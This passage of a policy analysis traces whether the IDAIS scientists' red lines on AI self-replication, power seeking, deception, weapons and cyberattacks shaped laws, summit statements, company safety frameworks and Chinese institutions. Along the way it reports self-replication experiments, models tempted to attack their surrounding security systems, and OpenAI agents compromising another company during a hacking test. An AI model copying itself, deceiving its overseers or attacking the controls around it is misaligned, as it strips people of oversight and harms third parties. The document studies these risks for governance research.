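The match was also temporary, because President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. The scientists' case for registration had not changed since 2023, but there was a new president. The order came before the statement and is no longer in force, so the request for registration has had no visible effect on federal policy.

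Europe has something closer to registration. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a model reaches the level of "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale harm that only the most capable models could cause. The Act presumes a model has reached this level once its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, about six weeks after the Oxford statement, so this counts as a textual match, but a weak one, because they were already discussing special duties for the most powerful models before the statement came out.

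### The Seoul ministerial statement

On May 22, 2024, ten weeks after the Beijing meeting, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative adopted the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They wrote that a model could pose severe risks if it was able or inclined to evade human oversight, including through "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission". The Beijing red line in the IDAIS statement prohibits systems that can copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance".

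The ministers' text is closer to the scientists' wording than any other government text in this comparison. The ministers also mention deception, and assistance to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons. Like the scientists, they refer to the conventions that ban those weapons.

But most of this language was already in use. ARC Evals, an American group that tests AI models, was using the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023. The US executive order had covered self-replication and non-state actors' access to biological weapons. According to the UK government's summary, participants at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 had recognized misuse and loss of control as particularly pressing. Anyone who wanted to ban self-copying without banning supervised experiments might write the remaining phrase, "without explicit human approval".

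The scientists presented their red lines to Chinese officials in Beijing, but China did not join the Seoul agreement, although its representatives attended the ministerial meetings (MLex, 2024). If the red lines reached the ministers who did sign, they must have reached them some other way. The ministers cite a scientific source, the interim version of the international report that Yoshua Bengio chairs, but they do not mention IDAIS or use the words "red line".

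The ministers' agreement was also weaker than the Beijing red lines. They planned to identify thresholds where risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", so a developer could still release a model that passed a threshold if it had adequate safeguards. Under the red lines, the model should not have the ability at all. The ministers left out power seeking too. The article on the OECD's site suggests one reason, which is that "unduly" increasing power is hard to define, while self-replication involves identifiable actions that a tester can look for. That doesn't explain why the ministers also left out cyberattacks.

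The wording of the Seoul statement is therefore a fairly good match, but the follow-up was disappointing. The ministers hoped to have proposals for thresholds ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this goal as the main result of the Seoul meeting. But France turned the Paris summit toward investment and innovation, and governments adopted no thresholds there. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised", and companies presented their safety frameworks in hotels around the city.

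### The EU code of practice

The EU code contains more of what the scientists asked for than any other text compared here. It tells developers of general-purpose models how they can comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the code as the default way to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission appointed independent experts to draft the safety chapter, according to the experts' account on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Bengio, a founder of IDAIS, helped write the code as chair of the working group on technical measures to reduce risk, which started work in October 2024, a month after the Venice meeting.

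The final chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is dated July 10, 2025. The table compares it with the requests from Beijing and Venice.

| Request | Matching words in the code | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| No self-copying, self-improvement or creation of comparable systems (Beijing) | "self-replication, self-improvement" and "autonomously creating or improving AI models" | Developers assess these as sources of risk; the code does not ban them |
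| No undue increase in power (Beijing) | "power-seeking behaviour" | As above |
| No substantial help with weapons of mass destruction (Beijing) | "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" | Also covers accidents |
| No autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious losses (Beijing) | "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" | Also covers help to human attackers |
| No consistent deception of designers or regulators (Beijing) | "deception" as a source of loss of control | Developers must also reduce the risk that models deceive their testers |
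| Early-warning thresholds (Venice) | Measurable risk tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities" | Each developer defines its own tiers |
| A quantitative safety case (Venice) | "a detailed justification" of why the risks are acceptable | Risk estimates may be qualitative |
| Independent audits before release (Venice) | Testing by "independent external evaluators" | Developers are exempt if the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or if they cannot find qualified evaluators |
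| One third of AI research budgets for safety (Beijing) | Risk work merits "significant investment of time and resources" | No figure |

All five red lines appear in the code in some form, but as risks to manage. A developer that signs the code promises to go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable, which it judges by criteria it wrote itself. If the risks are too high, it must restrict, withhold or recall the model until it has reduced them. It explains its reasoning to the EU's AI Office but doesn't need the office's approval before release. The Venice signatories wanted states to be able to require approval from independent experts.

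Most of the matching words are common in writing about AI safety, so they are weak evidence of where the drafters found them. A more unusual match appears among the code's examples of safety measures, which include techniques that provide "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees". In Beijing the scientists had suggested that developers could use "quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs" to show that a system would not cross the red lines. Few companies were working on such methods, so the similar wording looks like a sign that the scientists' statement influenced the code.

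But *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a May 2024 paper whose authors include Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, uses the code's exact phrase in its abstract. All three had signed the Oxford statement. The phrase probably entered the code from their research, and the same research program may explain the Beijing statement's wording. Bengio helped draft the code, which makes influence more plausible here than anywhere else, but also harder to credit to IDAIS, because he did not need the dialogues to form his views.

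The drafters had many other sources. According to the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they relied mainly on the AI Act, along with research, international approaches, earlier EU codes and almost 430 consultation submissions. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* adds that a G7 code of conduct inspired the Act. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that a later draft drew mostly on companies' existing practices and their voluntary international commitments.

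That last point matters most because the Venice signatories also built on companies' voluntary policies, according to the IDAIS statement. Two groups that start from the same policies will both adopt capability thresholds, even if neither reads the other's work.

The first draft's chairs do not list IDAIS among their sources in their opening statement. The final chapter does not mention it in its recitals (the opening paragraphs that explain its purpose) or in its list of risks. One of the 430 submissions could have quoted the Venice statement without the draft showing it. For now, the code counts as a textual match. It would count as documented influence if one of the other chairs said that the Venice text had shaped it.

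The AI Act's duties for these developers have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission is scheduled to gain the power to enforce them in August 2026. The code therefore has the most legal backing of the texts compared here, although signing it is voluntary.

### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage in a single incident. The model must contribute to the harm by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping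 its developer's or user's control.

Three of the Beijing red lines are recognizable in the law, those on weapons, cyberattacks and, more loosely, autonomous replication. A fourth appears in the requirement that developers report incidents such as a model deceiving them to get around controls. The legislators also replaced the scientists' "serious financial losses" with a number. The law is therefore a textual match, written as it would be if a government took the red lines seriously and wanted to make them enforceable.

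The details of SB 53 suggest that it grew out of earlier American policy rather than the scientists' statements. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in Biden's executive order. Its predecessor, SB 1047, also used that figure and covered mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and crimes by autonomous systems. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, a month before the scientists met in Beijing. Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice, and the legislators credit that group in the findings at the start of SB 53.

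The IDAIS participants Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton publicly supported California's SB 1047 in 2024, but as individuals. Their letter to Governor Newsom was a much more direct attempt at persuasion than a statement addressed to governments in general, but he vetoed the bill.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is close to a red line. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it. The amended text follows California's law and drops the prohibition, which was the part closest to what the scientists wanted. Its wording also matches the scientists' statements, but most of the matching text comes from California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires developers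 to report safety incidents within 72 hours. That limit cannot have come from IDAIS, because its statements set no reporting deadlines.

Both laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot overturn a state law itself, which would take a court or Congress.

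### The June 2026 executive order

The most recent American text is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, six weeks after the London dialogue. It contains versions of the scientists' requests on pre-release testing, early access for defenders, infrastructure and information sharing.

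According to the Congressional Research Service, the order directs agencies to develop a classified test to determine which models have cyber capabilities that make them "covered frontier models." Developers may then give the government 30 days to examine a model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order also sets up a clearinghouse for information on AI-related vulnerabilities and offers cyber defense tools to states and local authorities.

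The scientists pressed hardest for legally binding thresholds, but the American government made its review entirely voluntary. The Congressional Research Service warns that this could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. The order also deals mainly with cybersecurity, while half of the London statement concerns biological weapons.

Six weeks is very little time for a statement from London to shape a White House order that involves the Treasury, the Pentagon and the National Security Agency. Officials also had a more immediate reason to act, since they were evidently watching the models themselves. By early July the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The order's text matches the statement's, but a shared cause, the sudden improvement of AI at hacking, probably explains almost all of the similarity.

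### Scientific reports that governments commissioned or hosted

IDAIS participants have also worked on scientific documents with official backing. Governments may take these documents more seriously because they requested them, but the people who write them generally have less freedom to say what governments should do.

The International AI Safety Report is the best known of these later international texts. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support it on November 2, 2023, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The Oxford statement, published two days earlier, does not request such a report, so IDAIS cannot claim that its statement led to the report. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, with Bengio as chair and the other three IDAIS founders among the senior advisers.

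The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out on February 3, 2026. In their summary, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) write that more than 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over the content. However, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute, the UK commissioned the report and provides the secretariat through its AI Security Institute, while an advisory panel of government nominees shapes the report's scope and reviews drafts. IISD's list of countries on the panel includes China but not the United States.

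Policy recommendations are outside the scope of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, according to AI Governance Tracker. The report can describe capability tests and incident reporting as useful practices, but it can't recommend that governments require them. This restriction probably makes it easier for rival states to nominate advisers to the same panel.

Officials do cite the report. The Seoul ministers mentioned its interim version, and the experts who advised Newsom cited the 2025 edition in their own report, which the California legislators then credited in SB 53. The IDAIS statements have no such documented link to a law. The link shows that the scientists' report was part of the evidence, but not that any clause depended on it, since the main elements of California's approach were already in the bill of February 2024. Despite the report's official backing, RUSI reports that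 the organizers of the Paris summit relegated discussion of the new edition to a back room.

The Singapore Consensus is closer to IDAIS in its membership. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists fourteen steering committee members, at least half of whom have signed an IDAIS statement, including all four IDAIS founders. Singapore's government hosted the meetings behind the Consensus in April 2025 and May 2026, and officials from its media and technology regulator served in the secretariat for the second edition.

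More than 100 people contributed, including staff from AI safety institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea, the EU's AI Office, India's technology ministry and a Chinese government research academy. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei also contributed. No US government official is listed. Everyone took part as an individual, so an official's participation does not commit their ministry.

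The contributors call the document a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", but they sort their research priorities by policy area. Several priorities resemble requests from the London dialogue a month before the 2026 meeting, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data and screening orders for synthetic DNA. This is even weaker evidence of influence on governments than the other resemblances, because many of the same people worked on both texts.

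The conference itself may be a better candidate for the dialogues' influence. In Beijing the scientists called for "in-depth AI safety conferences and workshops" and a stronger international research network. Ong Chen Hui of the Singapore regulator signed the Venice statement, and seven months later Singapore hosted the first meeting. The conference matches the Beijing call, and Ong is a plausible link between the dialogue and the host. But the contributors describe their work as a complement to the International AI Safety Report, not a response to IDAIS, and Singapore may have wanted to host such a meeting anyway.

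The Singapore Consensus also cost governments very little. The Venice signatories had asked for global research funds, while the Singapore Consensus only lists what such funds could pay for, and its contributors hope to inform research funding. Their summary of changes between the two editions describes new capabilities, incidents and research needs, but no budget or testing program that came out of the first edition.

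In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly established an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The panel reviews existing research and writes an annual report, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. It presents the report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states that first met in Geneva in July 2026. China's ambassador spoke there about "Bridging AI Divides", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026).

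The Venice signatories described a body that would coordinate national safety authorities and hold states to minimum safeguards. The UN's design includes no such coordinating body, and the UN panel has no authority over states or developers. UN members had already committed to creating a panel in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted two weeks after the Venice meeting but had been negotiating for months before it.

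## Comparing the red lines with company safety policies and tests

Developers can act on the scientists' requests without waiting for a law. Most large American developers have published a frontier safety policy, a set of rules on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. These policies are the natural place to look for an effect on companies because they tie specific steps to specific capabilities. But companies can rewrite their own policies, so it also matters whether any company has delayed, altered or withheld a model.

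### The red lines in three American policies

The table compares the Beijing red lines with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Copying and self-improvement are a single red line in the Beijing statement, but the companies treat them very differently.

| Red line | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
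|---|---|---|---|
| Copying itself | No threshold | No threshold; a subject for research | No threshold; security measures should also stop a model from stealing its own files |
| Improving itself | Could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed | "High": like a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. "Critical": fully automated AI research | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or can do the work of any AI research team at Google |
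| Seeking power | Partly: could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | No threshold; acquiring resources is part of the research on copying | Partly: might significantly undermine human control |
| Helping to build weapons | Significantly helps people with basic training, or replaces rare experts in designing new weapons | "High": helps novices create known threats. "Critical": helps experts create new ones, or makes them unaided | Helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm |
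| Cyberattacks | No threshold | "High": automates attacks on fairly well-defended targets. "Critical": finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
| Deception | No separate threshold; evidence of honesty is part of the case against sabotage | No threshold; a subject for research | Can get around basic oversight and knows enough about its situation to use this |

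All three companies have thresholds for weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research. Self-copying has the weakest coverage, although it comes first on the Beijing list and the Seoul ministers described it in almost the same words. The companies also set high thresholds for harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the Beijing red line on cyberattacks starts at "serious financial losses".

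The scientists mostly wanted systems without these abilities, while the companies accept the abilities and promise safeguards. At OpenAI, a model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and a "Critical" model also needs them during development. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified which safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model, which is the closest thing to a red line in the three policies. Google DeepMind requires a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a critical level, but an internal body judges the case. For misuse risks, this review does not restrict internal use or further development. Anthropic promises to keep its protections against weapons misuse at least as strong as they are now, and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

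Anthropic comes closest to the Venice proposals, but in a part of its policy that it does not promise to follow. It recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate, and that countries harmonize their standards. The Venice signatories asked for much the same in 2024. One of them was Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who could plausibly have brought the proposals to the company. Anthropic may also have been extending its own idea, since an earlier version of its policy already required an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model could automate enough AI research.

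Google DeepMind calls the safety and security of frontier models "a global public good", a phrase that is also in the title of the Venice statement but that economists have used for decades. In a footnote, the company lists the sources that informed its policy, which include British government guidance, Anthropic, OpenAI, an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and METR, the testing group formerly called ARC Evals, but not IDAIS.

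### Which came first

Anthropic published its first policy on September 19, 2023, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). That was six weeks before the Oxford statement and almost six months before the Beijing one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the policy matched capability levels with safeguards and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI followed with its own policy in December 2023, so both companies had capability thresholds before the scientists had defined any red lines.

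Google DeepMind (2024) published the first version of its safety policy on May 17, 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting. The policy covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, areas that overlap with the red lines. But the company could also draw on two competitors' policies, and governments were going to ask developers for such policies at the Seoul summit a few days later.

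The scientists more likely borrowed from the companies than the other way around, since the Venice signatories built on the companies' policies. Governments seem to have borrowed from those policies too, since GovAI considers them a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

Companies also borrowed from each other and acknowledged it. OpenAI compares the format of its reports on capabilities and safeguards to Anthropic's, and says Meta helped inform its criteria for deciding which risks to track. These acknowledgments document influence only between developers. Since the companies evidently don't mind naming sources, their silence about IDAIS is a little more telling than a government's would be, though they might still be more likely to credit a report format than a general idea like a red line.

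Company staff also met Chinese experts in private. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had attended two meetings in Geneva, in July and October 2023, with experts from Tsinghua University and other state-backed Chinese institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organization, convened the meetings, and American, British and Chinese officials knew about them. The July meeting preceded all the policies above, so it could in theory have influenced them, but the organizer described the aim as drawing attention to AI's risks and opportunities, which is too general to trace in a company policy. The large Chinese AI companies did not take part, so the meetings did not connect the Western developers with their main Chinese competitors.

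### Promises that companies have loosened

Anthropic's original pledge to pause did not depend on what its competitors did. On February 24, 2026, it replaced the policy containing that pledge with one that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research.

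Anthropic still pledges to delay development and release if it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the obligation ends if the company stops believing that it has a significant lead. Anthropic also notes that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, as it always has been.

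Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. So Anthropic withdrew the pledge at about the time it might have become burdensome to keep. The timing doesn't show that avoiding this burden was the motive. The competition problem is real, and it is also a reason for the scientists to address most of their requests to governments.

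OpenAI loosened its policy in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). It now allows the release of "High" models with adequate safeguards. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its requirements. Before doing so, it must find that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce it publicly, and it must keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

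In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and split up "model autonomy", a category it had tracked until then. The split made self-copying a subject for research. OpenAI says nobody yet understands well enough how copying would lead to severe harm, though it might track the risk again later.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document about legal compliance, brings back some of what the company dropped. It has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, and OpenAI organizes it around "systemic risk", the EU's term. OpenAI most likely included these risks again because of the EU's rules. If so, regulation was more effective here than either the scientists' statements or the company's voluntary policy.

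Google DeepMind has strengthened its policy in some ways and weakened it in others. In April 2026 it added a lower tier of capability levels, so that some precautions start earlier, and raised the recommended security for several dangerous capabilities. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the update an improvement but criticizes the company's reliance on its own judgment. The policy no longer has a separate category for autonomy. It also lets the company cite a competitor's poorly protected model as a reason its own release is acceptable, since the release would add little risk.

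### Chinese commitments and the Shanghai framework

Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced in Seoul on May 21, 2024. Each company promised to decide for itself where a severe risk becomes intolerable, in effect drawing its own red lines, and to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point.

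Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing statement ten weeks before the company signed the commitments, so he had already endorsed the idea, which makes this a better match than most. But OpenAI and Google signed the same commitments even though none of their staff had signed an IDAIS statement, so a company evidently did not need the dialogues to agree to them.

Zhipu's signature seems to have led to little published policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, including companies from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, but none from China. METR compiled this version after September 2025, more than half a year past the deadline.

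In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, signed a separate set of safety commitments from the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and study frontier risks. These commitments overlap with the Oxford and Venice requests for testing and disclosure, but contain no capability thresholds and no promise to stop. The clearest personal link to IDAIS is Wei Kai of CAICT, the government academy that promotes the commitments, but he took part in the Shanghai dialogue seven months after the companies signed, too late to have shaped them.

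The link is much closer for the framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It defines "red lines" as thresholds that nobody should tolerate and "yellow lines" as early-warning indicators. A model below the yellow line needs only routine monitoring, while one between the lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, its developer should suspend development, deployment or both. The lab is itself a developer and co-hosted the Shanghai dialogue the same month.

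A year earlier, in May 2024, Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, spoke in a ministers' session at the Seoul summit. In his remarks, which Concordia AI published, he cited the five red lines from the scientists' Beijing dialogue as an example for governments to draw on. He also proposed tests for "early warning indicators" that a model was approaching a red line, and protocols for responding to them.

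The influence on Tse's speech is documented, because he named the source himself. The Beijing red lines could have reached the ministers in Seoul through that speech, although officials usually settle the wording of such statements before ministers meet. For the Shanghai framework, the evidence is a strong textual match and a person involved in both texts. The early warnings may have passed from Tse to the Venice signatories, since he proposed them four months before they did.

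Chinese institutions were also testing models by then, according to Concordia AI. Tse told the ministers that a government-affiliated think tank and two state-funded labs were testing for threats such as cyberattacks and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions, and that several academic groups were studying autonomy and the misuse of AI in chemistry and biology. Some of this work began before the Beijing meeting, or too soon after it for the dialogue to be a likely cause.

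### Testing whether models can copy themselves

In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They tested two models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. They connected each model to software that let it run commands on a computer and told it to replicate itself. A trial counted as a success if a separate working copy was running at the end and no human had helped. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine.

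The result is less alarming than the paper's title suggests. The models already had access to their own files, nobody was trying to stop them, and they did not have to obtain or pay for a computer. The researchers had also told them to copy themselves, while the IDAIS red line concerns copying without human approval. The experiment is still partly relevant to that red line, because a model that can copy itself on request could presumably also do it unasked.

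In March 2025 the Fudan group reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could replicate themselves, including some with as few as 14 billion parameters. A month later, Britain's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that breaks replication down into separate skills, such as obtaining computing power and stealing a model's files. The institute found that models at the time had many of these skills but did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own.

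In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models against its framework and placed most of them below the yellow line for self-replication. Some reasoning models were above the yellow line, but none had passed the red line. Within the previous eight months, another institution in Shanghai had announced that models had crossed this red line. The two institutions used different tests, and the Beijing statement's wording didn't make clear which result was right. Both sets of experiments respond to the signatories' request for working tests, whether or not the researchers had the statement in mind.

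The Fudan paper did not lead OpenAI to treat AI self-replication as an urgent risk. The company stopped tracking self-replication as a main category four months after the paper came out.

### Models that companies delayed, altered or withheld

OpenAI delayed Astra, a model still in development, after the model approached one of the company's own thresholds. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls.

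OpenAI was also dealing with an incident that did not involve Astra. During a hacking test, its agents had compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both this incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the models it planned to release next. It also paused its largest planned run, which it restarted on August 28.

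OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level, and released the model on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning. A limited set of organizations got it first, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI restricted the most advanced hacking capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. The delay was short, but OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

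This resembles the London signatories' requests for delayed release and early access for defenders. But OpenAI's policy already included the Critical threshold for cyberattacks a year before the London meeting, and the company attributes the slowdown to its own tests and the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's safety policy changed its behavior, but nothing in the company's account suggests that the scientists were the reason.

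OpenAI also interpreted its own promise loosely. Its policy required it to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, but it continued smaller-scale training under tighter controls. It had expected to update the policy before any model reached this level, but on August 18, eleven days after the warning about Astra, it still described that update as future work.

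By the standard the scientists set in Beijing, Astra probably should not exist. Their red line rules out systems that can carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own. According to OpenAI, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In one test it built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. (OpenAI tested whether the attacks worked, not how much money a victim would lose, so this is not quite the test in the red line.)

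OpenAI argues that safeguards make up for the ability. In a test of attempts to get around restrictions on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company has further layers of detection behind those refusals. In another test, OpenAI tempted the models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this 56% of the time, and Astra never did. These figures are encouraging, but they measure how likely Astra is to attack rather than its ability to do so.

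The US government also kept a model with advanced cyber capabilities from users by ordering Anthropic to suspend access to it. As of July 2026, Anthropic's own policy had no cyber threshold that could have required the suspension.

The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the model in October 2026, to make it less useful to attackers. The Next Web reported that this cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot still released a model that was far better at hacking than its predecessor.

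The London signatories had recommended this kind of filtering six months earlier, but only for biological knowledge, so the textual match is weak. Researchers had also been discussing such filtering well before London. It is still a sensible choice for an open-weight model, because people who download the files can switch off a company's monitoring but would have to retrain the model to put the missing material back.

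## Interviews and official documents on the dialogues' effect in China

If the dialogues have influenced any government, it is most likely China's, because several Chinese participants advise the state. The most detailed evidence concerns the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 as the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere.

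### The Carnegie study

In June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment published Singer, Elmgren and Guest's *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study of CnAISDA's origins. It draws on dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Communist Party documents. The text quotes none of the interviewees, so it is hard to judge how close they were to the decisions. The researchers also have some stake in the subject, since Singer convenes Track II dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts, and Guest co-wrote 2023 advice for organizers of such dialogues with Fynn Heide, a co-founder of the Safe AI Forum.

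Their main finding is that CnAISDA exists because a small group of well-connected experts did years of preparatory work. They profile four of them: Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. At least three of the four have signed IDAIS statements.

On this account, some Chinese scientists were already worried about catastrophic risks in the late 2010s. In 2023 they began to say so alongside foreign colleagues, first in a one-sentence public statement on extinction risk in May and then in the Oxford statement in October. The turning point was the Bletchley summit in November, which China attended. The British and American governments announced the first AI safety institutes there, giving Chinese experts a model to copy.

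The idea surfaced in public in June 2024 at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of AI, when Max Tegmark, an American researcher, raised the subject of AI safety institutes and several Chinese panelists said they would like China to have one. Both Tegmark and the academy had ties to the IDAIS network, since he had signed its Oxford statement and the academy had co-hosted its Beijing dialogue. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then bid to become the Chinese institute, and some put up websites that claimed to represent it. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations with a name close to CnAISDA's Chinese name. CnAISDA officially launched five months later, on the sidelines of the Paris summit.

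Singer and colleagues trace CnAISDA's international origins chiefly to Bletchley. They treat the Oxford statement as one influence among several, along with the extinction statement and Chinese scientists' work on the International AI Safety Report, and do not claim that IDAIS produced CnAISDA. They also think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to get a seat in international talks, and write that for the Party leadership it is "a passport to important conversations".

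This is good evidence that people who took part in IDAIS influenced Chinese policy, but much weaker evidence that IDAIS itself did. The same people had been warning about AI before the dialogues began. By the time of the Paris summit, ten jurisdictions had launched an AI safety institute and several Chinese groups were competing to run one, so China would probably have had some version of CnAISDA without IDAIS.

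The dialogues may have had more effect on what CnAISDA talks about. When France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. CnAISDA did discuss the catastrophic risks that had motivated the first institutes. Its leading figures included people who had just spent more than a year signing statements about those risks.

The document that CnAISDA handed out in Paris fits this explanation. It calls for a scientific consensus on "risks and red lines", for "early warning thresholds" and for more investment in safety research, all of which the IDAIS signatories had requested in Beijing or Venice. It also mentions "various consensuses formed within the scientific community" as a sign that countries want to cooperate. This may refer to the IDAIS texts, which IDAIS calls consensus statements, but the document doesn't name any.

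The Chinese version matches the Venice statement slightly less well. It calls for early warning about systems that could cause a catastrophe, but the word "thresholds", which most resembles the statement, appears only in the English. The similarity is in the wording, and it is probably the closest one in China. Even if the document had named IDAIS, that would have been weak evidence that the dialogues had influenced the state, because the people citing them would have been participants.

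### How the experts reach China's leaders

Professors have more influence on policy in China than in most Western countries. Singer and colleagues describe academics as one of the main ways that ideas reach the leadership, and say that Tsinghua University, where Yao, Xue and Fu all work, has the central role in conveying ideas about AI.

Xue probably has the best access of the four. He advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the expert committee that wrote the government's 2021 ethical norms for AI. He has lectured three times to the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, according to an anonymous analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk. But the most recent lecture, in 2019, was on emergency management, so he can't have used it to pass on anything from IDAIS.

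In July 2024 several Chinese institutions published a report, with Xue as lead drafter, that described AI safety as a global public good. Two months later Xue and the other Venice signatories used the same phrase in the title of their statement. Xue, a Chinese government adviser, seems to have brought the idea to the dialogue. Later Chinese policies that resemble the Venice statement could therefore be based on a source inside China.

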